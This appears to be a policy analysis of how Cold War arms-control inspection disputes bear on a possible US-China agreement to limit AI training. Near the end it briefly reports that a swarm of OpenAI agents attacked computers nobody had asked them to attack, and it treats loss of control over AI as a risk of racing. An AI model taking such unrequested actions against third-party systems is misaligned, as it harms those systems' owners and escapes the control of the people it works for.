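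Part of the saving comes from better training methods, and part may come from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress depends on it. If the accusation is right, better defences at American companies would widen the gap without any change in chips.

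A cap of 10^26 FLOP on a single training run would have stopped Grok 4 but not Kimi K2 Thinking. The state with more computing power reaches such a cap first, even when its rival's models are nearly as good.

### How a narrow lead differs from a wide one

By 1962 the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It has no monopoly in AI, since China already has models about as good as the best American ones of several months earlier. A seven-to-one ratio in computing power looks more like the warhead advantage of 1962. But by then the Soviet arsenal could already do catastrophic damage, so each further American warhead added less, whereas additional computing power may keep its value. Anthropic argues that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and use AI models to build better ones, so that an advantage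 in chips grows into an advantage in methods.

The size of the lead affects how much delay a leader can tolerate. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and stops training under a limits-first agreement, while the laggard secretly continues at its usual pace. The laggard would catch up after eight months, so an inspection system that needs a year to discover the violation would be too slow. With a 24-month lead, the leader would still have a year to respond. The 120 days that the MIRI draft gives states to register their chips would use up half of an eight-month lead.

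A narrow lead is thus a reason for the leader to insist on verification first. It is also a reason to fear inspection at home, because a close rival could quickly use a training method that an inspector learned. A rival far behind and short of chips would gain less from the same secret. A close rival may also refuse a freeze because it hopes to overtake the leader, whereas McGuire expects a China far behind to see more value in limits on the United States.

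A government's willingness to accept limits also depends on how it expects the gap to change. A leader whose advantage is shrinking has reason to accept limits soon, while they would still preserve its lead, and a rival that is catching up has reason to wait. In 2026, officials in Washington could conclude from chip production that their relative position will improve, and officials in Beijing could conclude the same about theirs from model scores. If both did, neither government would be in a hurry to agree.

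Some American writers want to widen the lead before negotiating. Anthropic favours a lead of 12 to 24 months, arguing that a close race discourages safety measures and that talks with China go best from a position of strength. But the Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that trying to hold China back prevents the cooperation that safety requires. It adds that either government might consider attacking data centres if it believed the other was close to a decisive advantage. The early Cold War does not clearly support either side. The United States failed to get an agreement in 1946, when it had a nuclear monopoly, and again in the spring of 1962, when its arsenal was much larger than the Soviet Union's.

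### States other than the United States and China

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands matter because their companies supply chips, memory or chipmaking machines. These countries could help inspectors count new chips at the factory. They also earn money from each chip, so they would lose more from a limit on chip stocks than from a cap on training runs.

Other countries matter as hosts of AI data centres. Gulf states are investing heavily in them, though Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt that investment. Malaysia shows how an inventory could miss chips in a host or transit country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 Europe will own about 5 percent of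 the world's AI computing power, and that other countries besides the United States and China will own about another 11 percent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would leave all of that computing power uninspected.

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a training limit would have little direct effect on them, and compute transparency would expose few of their secrets. A limit on chips would still hurt them if it made AI services scarcer or more expensive. The Cairo Review essay warns that governments outside the two leading countries, including American allies, are losing the ability to judge how close the leading companies are to far more capable AI. These governments therefore have reason to favour disclosure by both powers, whichever is ahead.

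## Did being ahead or being open decide the Cold War positions?

Between 1946 and 1962 the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and was also the more open society. Either fact could explain why it wanted inspection first, and because both held throughout, the record of those years cannot show which one mattered. If the United States wanted inspection because it was ahead, a country that leads in AI should want inspection too. But perhaps it wanted inspection because foreign inspectors would have learned little about America that wasn't already public. In that case, an AI leader with valuable secrets in its data centres might resist the transparency that the United States once demanded (the *inversion* hypothesis).

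### What each explanation predicts

Being ahead could lead a state to demand inspection. A limit takes more from the leader than from the laggard, so the leader loses more if the laggard cheats. The leader can also wait for inspectors, because the existing balance suits it. The laggard wants the limit to take effect soon and does not want to reveal how far behind it is. If this explanation is right, states should change their positions when their ranks change. In a class of weapons where the Soviet Union led, we would expect Moscow to have insisted on inspection and Washington to have wanted quick cuts.

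Openness could explain a state's position because it affects how much inspectors would learn. In a country with a free press and private arms companies, much of what inspectors could see is already public, so the country gives up little by admitting them and gains a view of a rival that publishes almost nothing. If this explanation is right, a state's position should change when inspections become more or less revealing, even if the state is no further ahead or behind.

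Both explanations can be partly right, because an agreement contains a limit and a system of inspection, and a state can want one without the other. The later cases fit best if a state's rank mainly affects whether it wants the limit, and its secrecy mainly affects how much inspection it will accept.

### Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), gives the most developed account of why inspection is hard to agree on. Two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation for why they arm anyway is that each fears the other will cheat. Since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors see everything, Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do this.

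In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches it and can respond by arming or attacking. Monitoring detects a violation with some probability, which they write as τ. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- Under the transparency requirement, τ must be high enough that cheating does not pay. The lowest sufficient value, τ_min, rises if a state can arm quickly or if the forbidden weapon would greatly change the balance.
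- Under the security requirement, inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to abandon the agreement and exploit what it has learned. The highest safe value is τ_max.

An agreement with inspectors is possible only if the transparency needed to verify it is no greater than the most the states will accept. If satellites and spies already provide more transparency than verification requires, the states can make an agreement without inspectors.

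A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose cheating gains a state 3 units if nobody notices and costs it 2 if the other side catches it in time. The state will comply if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

2τ ≥ 3(1 − τ), so τ ≥ 0.6

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 4 units to the inspecting state, and that inspection thorough enough to reach τ gives it collateral information worth 5τ in a war or an arms race. It will keep the agreement if

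5τ ≤ 4, so τ ≤ 0.8

Any probability of detection between 60 and 80 percent would therefore work. In a more secretive country, the same inspections might reveal information worth 8τ. The ceiling would then fall to 50 percent, below the 60 percent needed to deter cheating, and the two states could not agree even though both would gain from doing so.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely accept as much monitoring as its rival wanted. Their original model is more complicated because the states bargain repeatedly, and the inspected state can expel the inspectors and then arm openly. An extension in which both states can arm gives similar results.

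The theory covers whether an agreement is possible but not the order of its steps, though it is easy to extend to that question. Under a verification-first agreement, the inspecting state collects information immediately but has to wait for the benefits of the limit. If the wait reduced the value of the agreement from 4 units to 2.5, the ceiling in the first example would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the agreement would fail. Khrushchev described this danger to McCloy in 1961. A limits-first agreement begins with a period without inspectors, when τ depends on satellites and spies alone. If τ is less than 0.6 during that period, a state gains by cheating.

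Coe and Vaynman give a small role to which side is ahead. They argue that the desire to stay ahead cannot by itself explain why agreements fail, because a government that believes in its own superiority should still prefer to have it at the lowest cost. This argument is less convincing when the only way to keep the lead cheaply is an agreement that the side that is behind has no reason to sign. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) counts advantage, along with disarmament and stability, among the aims governments have pursued in arms talks. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Maurer found that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

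### Evidence from Iraq and from the years between the world wars

Iraq's dispute with United Nations inspectors shows how damaging collateral information can be. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to this office because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials concluded from the obstruction that Iraq still had weapons to hide. Iraq was weaker and more secretive than the United States, so either difference could explain its behaviour.

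Interwar Britain is a more useful case because it was an open parliamentary democracy that refused inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it discovered how weak Britain was. France, by contrast, insisted on inspection because it wanted to be certain that Germany remained militarily inferior, as we would expect of a leading power if being ahead decides a country's position. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

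The great powers limited battleships in the naval treaties of Washington and London. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check whether countries were complying. No such agreement was possible for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could soon switch to making bombers.

The British case shows that "open society" is too broad an explanation. A country can have a free press and still have sites where inspection would do it great harm. The harm depends on how much inspectors would learn at the particular places they need to visit, and how useful that would be to a rival. Being ahead or behind also affects the harm, because a leader may have technology that others could copy and a laggard may have weaknesses it wants to hide.

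### What officials wrote in private during the early Cold War

American officials were making this calculation while their government publicly demanded inspection. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate on a proposed census of armed forces. The CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would expose more American secrets. Overall, it expected the United States to gain more collateral information, because the Soviet Union was the more closed country. But it thought detailed inspection of atomic research would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily". It therefore advised the government to keep inspectors away from technical specifications.

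This estimate strongly supports the openness explanation, since it gives openness as the reason inspection favoured the United States. It also shows that being ahead could give a country more to lose from inspection, because the United States worried most about inspectors in atomic research, where it had the technical lead.

Soviet internal records from these years are harder to obtain. An American paper of 1963 described the main Soviet objection as the military risk that inspectors might supply targets for an attack on Soviet missiles. According to the paper, Soviet leaders also objected to any authority on their territory that they did not control. These are American guesses about Soviet motives, but they agree with what Khrushchev and Zorin said in 1961. The Soviet disarmament proposal of 1959 had raised the same objection.

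In the same year, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty. It was still as far behind in nuclear weapons, but inspectors in Antarctica would not see Soviet military bases. If it had refused inspection elsewhere simply because it was behind, or out of habit or ideology, it should have refused in Antarctica too.

The United States occasionally proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. In 1964, it proposed freezing both countries' missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with extensive inspection. A senior American official later admitted that inspectors counting each side's weapons were no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. His colleagues feared that Soviet visitors would learn how American warheads worked. The American demands of 1946–1962 may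 therefore overstate how much inspection the United States would have tolerated, because it rarely expected anyone to accept them.

The Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have fixed it in second place. By 1972 it had caught up in missile launchers, and it agreed to a similar freeze in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute this agreement to satellites. The Americans could by then count missile silos from space, so they dropped their demand for inspectors, and the two sides limited launchers because satellites could not count the missiles themselves. But the Soviet Union's change in rank is an equally plausible reason for it to accept a limit it had earlier refused. Catching up did not change its attitude to inspectors, whom it continued to refuse until the mid-1980s.

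### The missile talks of 1987

The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty separate the two explanations better than anything from 1946–1962, because the Soviet Union was ahead in this class of weapons. The treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) reports that by January 1985 the Soviet Union had at least 396 launchers for the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. The United States had no comparable missiles in Europe until the end of 1983, and had 102 a year later.

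On limits, both governments behaved as one would expect given which was ahead. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their longer-range INF missiles. At the time the Soviet Union had hundreds of them, while the United States had only plans to deploy its own. The agency describes every Soviet proposal of 1981–1983 as an attempt to keep a large SS-20 force while preventing any American deployment. The agency was defending its own government's record, but the aim it describes is also what one would expect of the side that was ahead.

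Neither government took the position on inspections that being ahead or behind would suggest. The United States was behind but demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Soviet SS-20 launchers could move at night and hide from satellites, so verifying a ban required inspectors.

On 12 March 1987 the United States formally submitted its most intrusive plan yet for verifying missile cuts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, inspectors could visit any suspect site at short notice, and the host country could not refuse. About 200 people from each side would also work permanently at between six and 14 of the other's missile facilities. An American official said the Soviets could in principle ask to see the CIA's headquarters, but the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's. The official expected restraint because the Soviets had more to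 lose from such an exchange. Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole plan.

Moscow accepted the principle and asked for more. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that on 14 April Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered US Secretary of State George Shultz a more comprehensive system than the United States was ready for. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, said the American plan would bring inspectors only to the factory gates, while the Soviet plan would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were probably bluffs, but they also cite a Soviet adviser's papers, which show that officials had been seriously considering factory inspections since 1986.

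On 25 August the United States reduced its demands. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that the new plan sharply cut the number of inspections and dropped the permanent inspectors at missile factories. American spokesmen said this was possible because Gorbachev had agreed in July to abolish the missiles entirely, whereas the earlier plan had let each side keep 100 warheads. Under a total ban, any missile sighted would be a violation, and the factories would have to close.

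This official explanation is somewhat persuasive, and it resembles Khrushchev's case for abolishing all missiles at once. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, by contrast, a ban needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 because each hidden weapon matters more under a ban. But both countries had thousands of other nuclear warheads, so a few hidden INF missiles would not have changed the balance much.

Other evidence suggests that fear of spying was at least as important. On the day of the announcement, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said that the Soviets must not use verification to obtain American technology unrelated to the treaty. The CIA had recommended abandoning on-site inspection altogether. Officials nicknamed the original scheme "Fruit Loops" because it would have allowed Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. In 1988 the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency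 told Congress that inspections anywhere, at any time, would have put national security at unnecessary risk.

Coe and Vaynman date the American move towards narrower inspections to 1986, when engineers began designing equipment for them, but the government still asked for unrestricted access in its formal proposal of March 1987. It withdrew the demand only after the Soviet Union had begun to agree, which suggests that American officials had not fully considered the drawbacks for the United States until they expected to have to accept such inspections themselves. Three years earlier, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies had raised a similar objection in a debate over chemical weapons, arguing that the United States should not propose inspections it could not itself accept.

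The treaty the two leaders signed in December still allowed far more inspection than any earlier American–Soviet agreement. Each side handed over data on its missiles when it signed. Inspectors could check those data, watch the missiles being destroyed and return to former bases at short notice. They could also watch the gate of one missile plant in each country.

The Soviet plant had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's container. The scanner reduced the collateral information without reducing the chance of detecting a violation. In the numerical example, it would lower the value of what inspectors learn from 5τ to perhaps 2τ, and even certain detection would then be safe. The Soviets remained suspicious and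 later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

*DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, a defence of the treaty in a CIA file, acknowledged that these arrangements could not rule out a hidden Soviet missile. The United States had accepted a lower chance of detection in exchange for fewer Soviet visitors.

A change in rank cannot explain why the Soviet Union changed its position, because it still had more missiles to give up. It destroyed 1,846 under the INF Treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. Coe and Vaynman argue that Soviet leaders had revised their estimate of how much inspection would harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. Gorbachev had no reason to protect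 the generals from this embarrassment, and Akhromeev's political colleagues overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had mainly been an effort to hide inadequacies.

Domestic politics may explain as much as this reassessment does. In a February 1987 memorandum, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for concessions because a scandal had weakened Reagan and only a major Soviet initiative could produce a treaty before he left office. Vaynman's later book, according to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The Soviet Union was also becoming more open in general in 1987. None of these explanations depends on the Soviet Union's position in the arms race.

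### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but did not provide for any inspection. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would require states to declare certain laboratories and factories and to admit visitors. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. His main reasons were that the protocol would not make it easier to detect violations and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

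In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley was claiming that τ_min was higher than τ_max. That is plausible for biological weapons, because a state can make them in small laboratories with the equipment that produces vaccines. Inspectors would need to look closely at many sites that contain legitimate secrets.

The United States had given up its own biological weapons and so had no lead in them, but it led in commercial biotechnology and had a large biodefence programme. It also had good reason to want inspectors, because it knew that the Soviet Union had secretly built an enormous weapons programme in breach of the convention. Yet American officials opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 too, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix. The historians conclude that the United States gave up the chance to inspect Russian facilities mainly to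 protect its own biodefence work.

That earlier refusal weakens the alternative explanation that the George W. Bush administration disliked international agreements in general. But commercial secrets alone cannot explain the American decision, because European countries also had large pharmaceutical companies and their governments supported the protocol.

The convention also shows a risk of agreeing to limits first. The ban was nearly 30 years old when the United States rejected the protocol. Every member had already accepted the limit, so the protocol's supporters had nothing left to offer in exchange for inspection.

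### The Russian–Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space

At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty to ban weapons in space and the use of force against objects there. Their draft left verification to a possible later protocol. The United States objected that nobody could effectively verify such a ban. It also pointed out that the draft would permit ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which China had tested in January 2007. When Russia and China submitted a revised draft in 2014, the United States repeated these objections.

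The positions in 2008 look much like those of 1946. The United States had more satellites than any other country and depended on them more, and its two rivals wanted a ban before inspection. But Baruch had offered to disarm once an inspection system was working, and the United States made no comparable offer in 2008. It had already declared in its 2006 national space policy that it would oppose new legal restrictions on its use of space, so better inspection might not have changed its answer.

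This makes the case good evidence that a leader resists limits in the field where it leads, but weaker evidence about inspection. Inspecting satellites before launch would be one way to check a ban, but it would expose all three countries' reconnaissance satellites, and each would have had reasons to refuse. Verification might also fail for purely technical reasons, since a satellite that can approach another for repairs can also ram it.

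### Rank and the cost of inspection together

The table combines a state's rank in the restricted capability with how much inspectors would learn that a rival could use. "Costly" means they would learn a lot, whatever the reason.

| | Inspection is cheap for the state | Inspection is costly for the state |
|---|---|---|
| The state is ahead | It wants verification first. Example: the United States on nuclear weapons, 1946–1962. | It resists both the limit and intrusive inspection. Example: the Soviet Union on INF missiles, 1981–1983. |
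| The state is behind | It wants both the limit and strict inspection. Example: the United States on INF missiles until the summer of 1987. | It wants limits first. Example: the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons, 1946–1962. |

The United States moved from the left column towards the right in August 1987, when it kept the ban and asked for less inspection. The Soviet Union moved the other way under Gorbachev. The American refusal of 2001 belongs in the upper right if biotechnology is the relevant capability. But the convention's limit was already in force, so the United States was refusing only inspection. The space treaty belongs in the upper row, but its column is uncertain.

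The evidence is better for the right-hand column than for the left. American documents from 1951 and 1964 show that inspection was never a small burden for the United States. It was a smaller burden than for the Soviet Union, and the United States risked even less by demanding it because the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. Even in 1946, the United States might have asked for less if it had truly expected inspectors to arrive.

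Almost all the examples come from two countries, and none shows a leader that had little to lose from inspection being overtaken while everything else stayed the same. A state's rank also depends on what one counts. In 1987 the Soviet Union led in INF missiles, but the two countries' long-range nuclear forces were roughly equal, so the United States could be considered level with its rival rather than behind. Even if it was level, the United States had lost the clear lead it held in 1946, yet it was still demanding strict inspection in March 1987. It backed away from that demand within six months, although the military balance barely changed in that time.

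The argument would also be circular if a state's refusal of inspection were the only evidence that it had much to lose from it, because no case could then contradict the table. The CIA estimate of 1951 and the Admiralty memorandum of 1932 avoid this problem, because officials wrote down what inspectors would learn before their governments had to accept or refuse a particular system. A forecast for AI would need the same kind of evidence from each country about data centres, chips and models.

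These cases are too few to establish a general law, but they are strong evidence against the claim that a leader demands inspection because it leads, since the Soviet Union refused inspection of the missiles in which it was ahead. They moderately support the view that how much inspection a state will accept depends on what it stands to lose from being inspected. They give somewhat weaker support to the view that whether a state wants the limit depends on whether it is ahead or behind.

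## What the United States would ask for as the leader

The United States is ahead of China in AI models, chips and computing power, so it would give up more under an equal limit. The same was true of nuclear weapons in 1946, when it demanded inspection. Whether it would demand inspection again depends largely on what foreign inspectors would learn in American data centres. The American government has not proposed a training limit to China, so the evidence is indirect and comes from what officials and companies said and did about related matters in 2025 and 2026.

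### Four positions open to a leader

The United States could insist on verification first, as Baruch did, or accept limits first and leave inspection for later. It could also demand *one-sided transparency*, in which China discloses its chips and the United States does not. Or it could choose *one-sided restriction*, proposing no agreement and holding China back through export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence.

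| Position | What China would have to do | What the United States would do | Inversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification-first | Disclose, then accept a limit | The same | No |
| Limits-first | Accept a limit, disclose later | The same | Yes, the two powers would have exchanged their positions of 1946 |
| One-sided transparency | Disclose | Disclose little or nothing | Yes |
| One-sided restriction | Manage with fewer chips | Neither disclose nor accept a limit | Not by itself |

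One-sided transparency counts as an inversion because the American proposals of 1946–1962 were reciprocal, at least on paper. One-sided restriction is harder to classify. A government that wants no limit does not need inspectors to enforce one, so its silence about inspection reveals little. A government can also guard its secrets while offering a deal. In August 1946, while Baruch was negotiating at the United Nations, the Atomic Energy Act stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

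A clear inversion would require the American government to seek a limit that bound China while refusing to let foreigners check American compliance as closely as it wanted to check China's. The refusal would also have to cover something Washington once demanded of others, such as access to sites or a count of what they hold. Refusing to show inspectors a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, would only continue an older policy, since the CIA already wanted to keep inspectors away from technical specifications in 1951.

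### Why Washington might want inspection first again

Many Americans who favour an agreement doubt that China would keep it. 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？* reports a scenario from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which democracies restrain themselves heavily because they believe China will do the same. China then abandons the arrangement, and its AI becomes powerful enough to give it geopolitical dominance. With a lead of only six to nine months, the United States would have little time to respond.

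Much about American data centres is also public. Most of the sites that Epoch AI has listed from public sources are in the United States, and it can estimate NVIDIA's output far more confidently than the number of chips smuggled into China. If the two governments exchanged lists of data centres and counts of chips, Washington would learn a good deal, but Beijing would learn little it could not already look up. The CIA reasoned the same way in 1951 about a census of armed forces.

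This argument works for lists and inventories but not for evidence of what the chips are computing. A low cap would require that evidence, and companies do not publish it.

### Why it might refuse inspectors at home

An AI inspection could give away more than an inspector's photographs of a missile base did in 1961, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model. Training methods are almost as valuable to a competitor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following includes distillation, reusing methods that American companies have proved, and espionage. By this estimate, Chinese access to American work has already halved the lead, and a careless inspection system could reduce it further.

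The same estimate can support the opposite conclusion, because if Chinese companies already learn a great deal from published papers, public models and spies, inspectors would add less to what they know. Well-designed inspections would also keep inspectors away from the weights. But an official approving the inspections would probably think more about the secrets that had not yet leaked.

In 1946 the American government owned the atomic secrets and could decide what to reveal. Private companies own the weights and methods of today's leading models, and they compete with one another as well as with China. These companies could ask Congress to protect them from inspection, and they would have a precedent. The United States refused the biological weapons protocol in 2001, which officials justified partly as a way to protect confidential business information.

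The same buildings could also hold government secrets. If a cluster trained a commercial model for part of the month and did classified work for the rest, inspectors checking compliance with a cap would need to account for the whole month. The government could exempt the classified work, but then China could claim the same exemption, and neither side could rule out a forbidden training run during the other's exempt hours.

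Washington therefore seems more likely to keep its Cold War demand for verification when that means lists and inventories, and to resist when it means network taps, operating records and visits. The lower the cap it wanted, the more reason it would have to resist the inspections that came with it. American officials ran into a similar problem in 1987, when Moscow began to accept their demand for inspections almost anywhere.

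### Daley's argument about a decisive lead

The commentator Mark Daley argued in August 2026 that a leader that expects a decisive advantage has no reason to accept monitoring. This would apply even if inspectors could keep every secret, because the leader would be rejecting the agreement itself, not just the inspectors.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 units to the leader and losing it costs 10, and that the leader thinks its chance of winning is *p*. The race is then worth

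10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

If an agreement that preserves the present balance is worth 3 units, the leader prefers to race whenever *p* is above 65 percent. At 80 percent the race is worth 6 units, so the leader will refuse even an agreement with perfect, free and harmless monitoring.

Now suppose that racing also carries a probability *q* of a disaster that costs the leader 50 units, such as losing control of an AI system. A leader that is 80 percent sure of winning will still race if

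6 − 50*q* > 3, so *q* < 0.06

The leader will prefer the agreement only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 6 percent. If it believes the stakes of winning and losing are 30 units instead of 10, the race is worth 18 units to it, and the chance of disaster would have to exceed 30 percent. A leader that believes the winner takes everything is therefore much harder to persuade if it is also confident of winning. A leader that thought it had an even chance of winning would expect to gain nothing from the race and would prefer the agreement whatever the stakes. But higher stakes would increase a leader's loss if the other side cheated, so it would demand stricter inspection.

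The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more developed model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that also includes the gap between the two players, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. In that model too, a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for an agreement that both sides would rationally accept.

Daley's premise is open to dispute. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that a lead in models does not automatically become military domination, because a country also needs factories, energy, minerals and trained people to turn software into something like a fleet of drones. If AI gives a large but temporary advantage, the leader has more reason to bargain. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level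 AI. That would make racing more dangerous even for a leader that was sure of its technology.

The Baruch Plan is also a problem for Daley's argument, because the United States offered to give up a complete monopoly on atomic bombs. But Baruch asked other countries to accept inspection before the United States gave anything up, and the monopoly was worth less than a permanent advantage because other countries could end it by building their own bombs. American leaders might not make such an offer if they thought AI could keep them ahead permanently.

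### What the American government has said and done

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Bernard Baruch had proposed such a body for atomic energy on behalf of the United States in 1946. Kratsios objected to international institutions, so his statement does not rule out an agreement under which two governments inspect each other.

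The Trump administration's response to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 was more relevant to limits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

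These statements fit Daley's argument only in part. Both men think the prize is enormous, but Bessent was describing what would happen if China got ahead, which doesn't suggest he was sure it wouldn't. A government worried about losing ground could in principle accept a limit that inspectors enforced on both sides. A president who considers the danger a hoax has much less reason to want any limit, so the question of whether verification or limits should come first doesn't arise.

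Export controls are the closest thing to a training limit in American policy towards China. They work like a limit on chip stocks, except that the United States imposes it on only one side, without that side's consent. The Cairo Review traces them largely to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI through the chips it needs. Many proposals for a mutual agreement are based on the same idea.

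Some supporters of export controls present them as a contribution to international rules. When a House committee asked in June 2025 how the United States could advance international norms for AI, a written answer in the hearing record listed stronger export controls first (U.S. Congress, 2025). In his written statement for the same hearing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark urged the government to close the loopholes that Chinese companies had exploited (Clark, 2025). Both statements put strengthening American restrictions on China before any mutual restraint.

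To enforce its export controls, the United States needs to know where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips that American companies export, but not for chips in American data centres. This transparency would be one-sided, although its purpose would be to stop smuggling rather than to enforce an arms agreement.

The government has applied one-sided restriction inconsistently. In December 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, but in the autumn of 2026 his administration tightened rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Officials who thought computing power would decide everything probably would not have approved the H200 sales unless they also believed selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

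The United States could also offer to lift its export controls in exchange for a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to be second permanently, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a deal that restrains both. The United States would then be using the controls much as Baruch used the atomic stockpile, as an advantage to give up once the other side had accepted the terms. One-sided restriction would become a step toward verification-first, but no American official has offered such an exchange.

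On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord would make companies more open to American auditors, but it sets no limit on training and gives foreign governments no right to check anything. The administration had also agreed with China that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents, so it does not object to exchanging some information.

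The U.S. government's conduct is closest to one-sided restriction, though its chip policy has elements of one-sided transparency. It is not yet an inversion, because the government has neither sought a mutual limit nor refused reciprocal inspections under one.

### What AI companies and their employees have asked for

Companies helped create the political climate that now makes a slowdown difficult. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry were asking for something else.

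In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the American government. They asked it to support international work on the technology and institutions that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI systems do the research. The signatories thought that AI companies were close to fully automating their own research and that this was dangerous, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their proposal was verification-first in a weak sense, because the tools would come before any limit, but developing them would not oblige anyone to disclose anything.

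The request in the employees' letter is also general enough to cover many policies, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, observes in its detailed examination of the letter.

Amodei changed his public position on slowing AI development during 2026. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he still thought a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

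His plan has three steps. AI companies admit independent evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He allows for some overlap between the steps. For China he proposes four levels of agreement, which The Indian Express and The New Indian Express describe:

1. A ban on AI assistance with biological weapons.
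2. Tests of powerful models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological risks and alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI.
4. A full pause, which he considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

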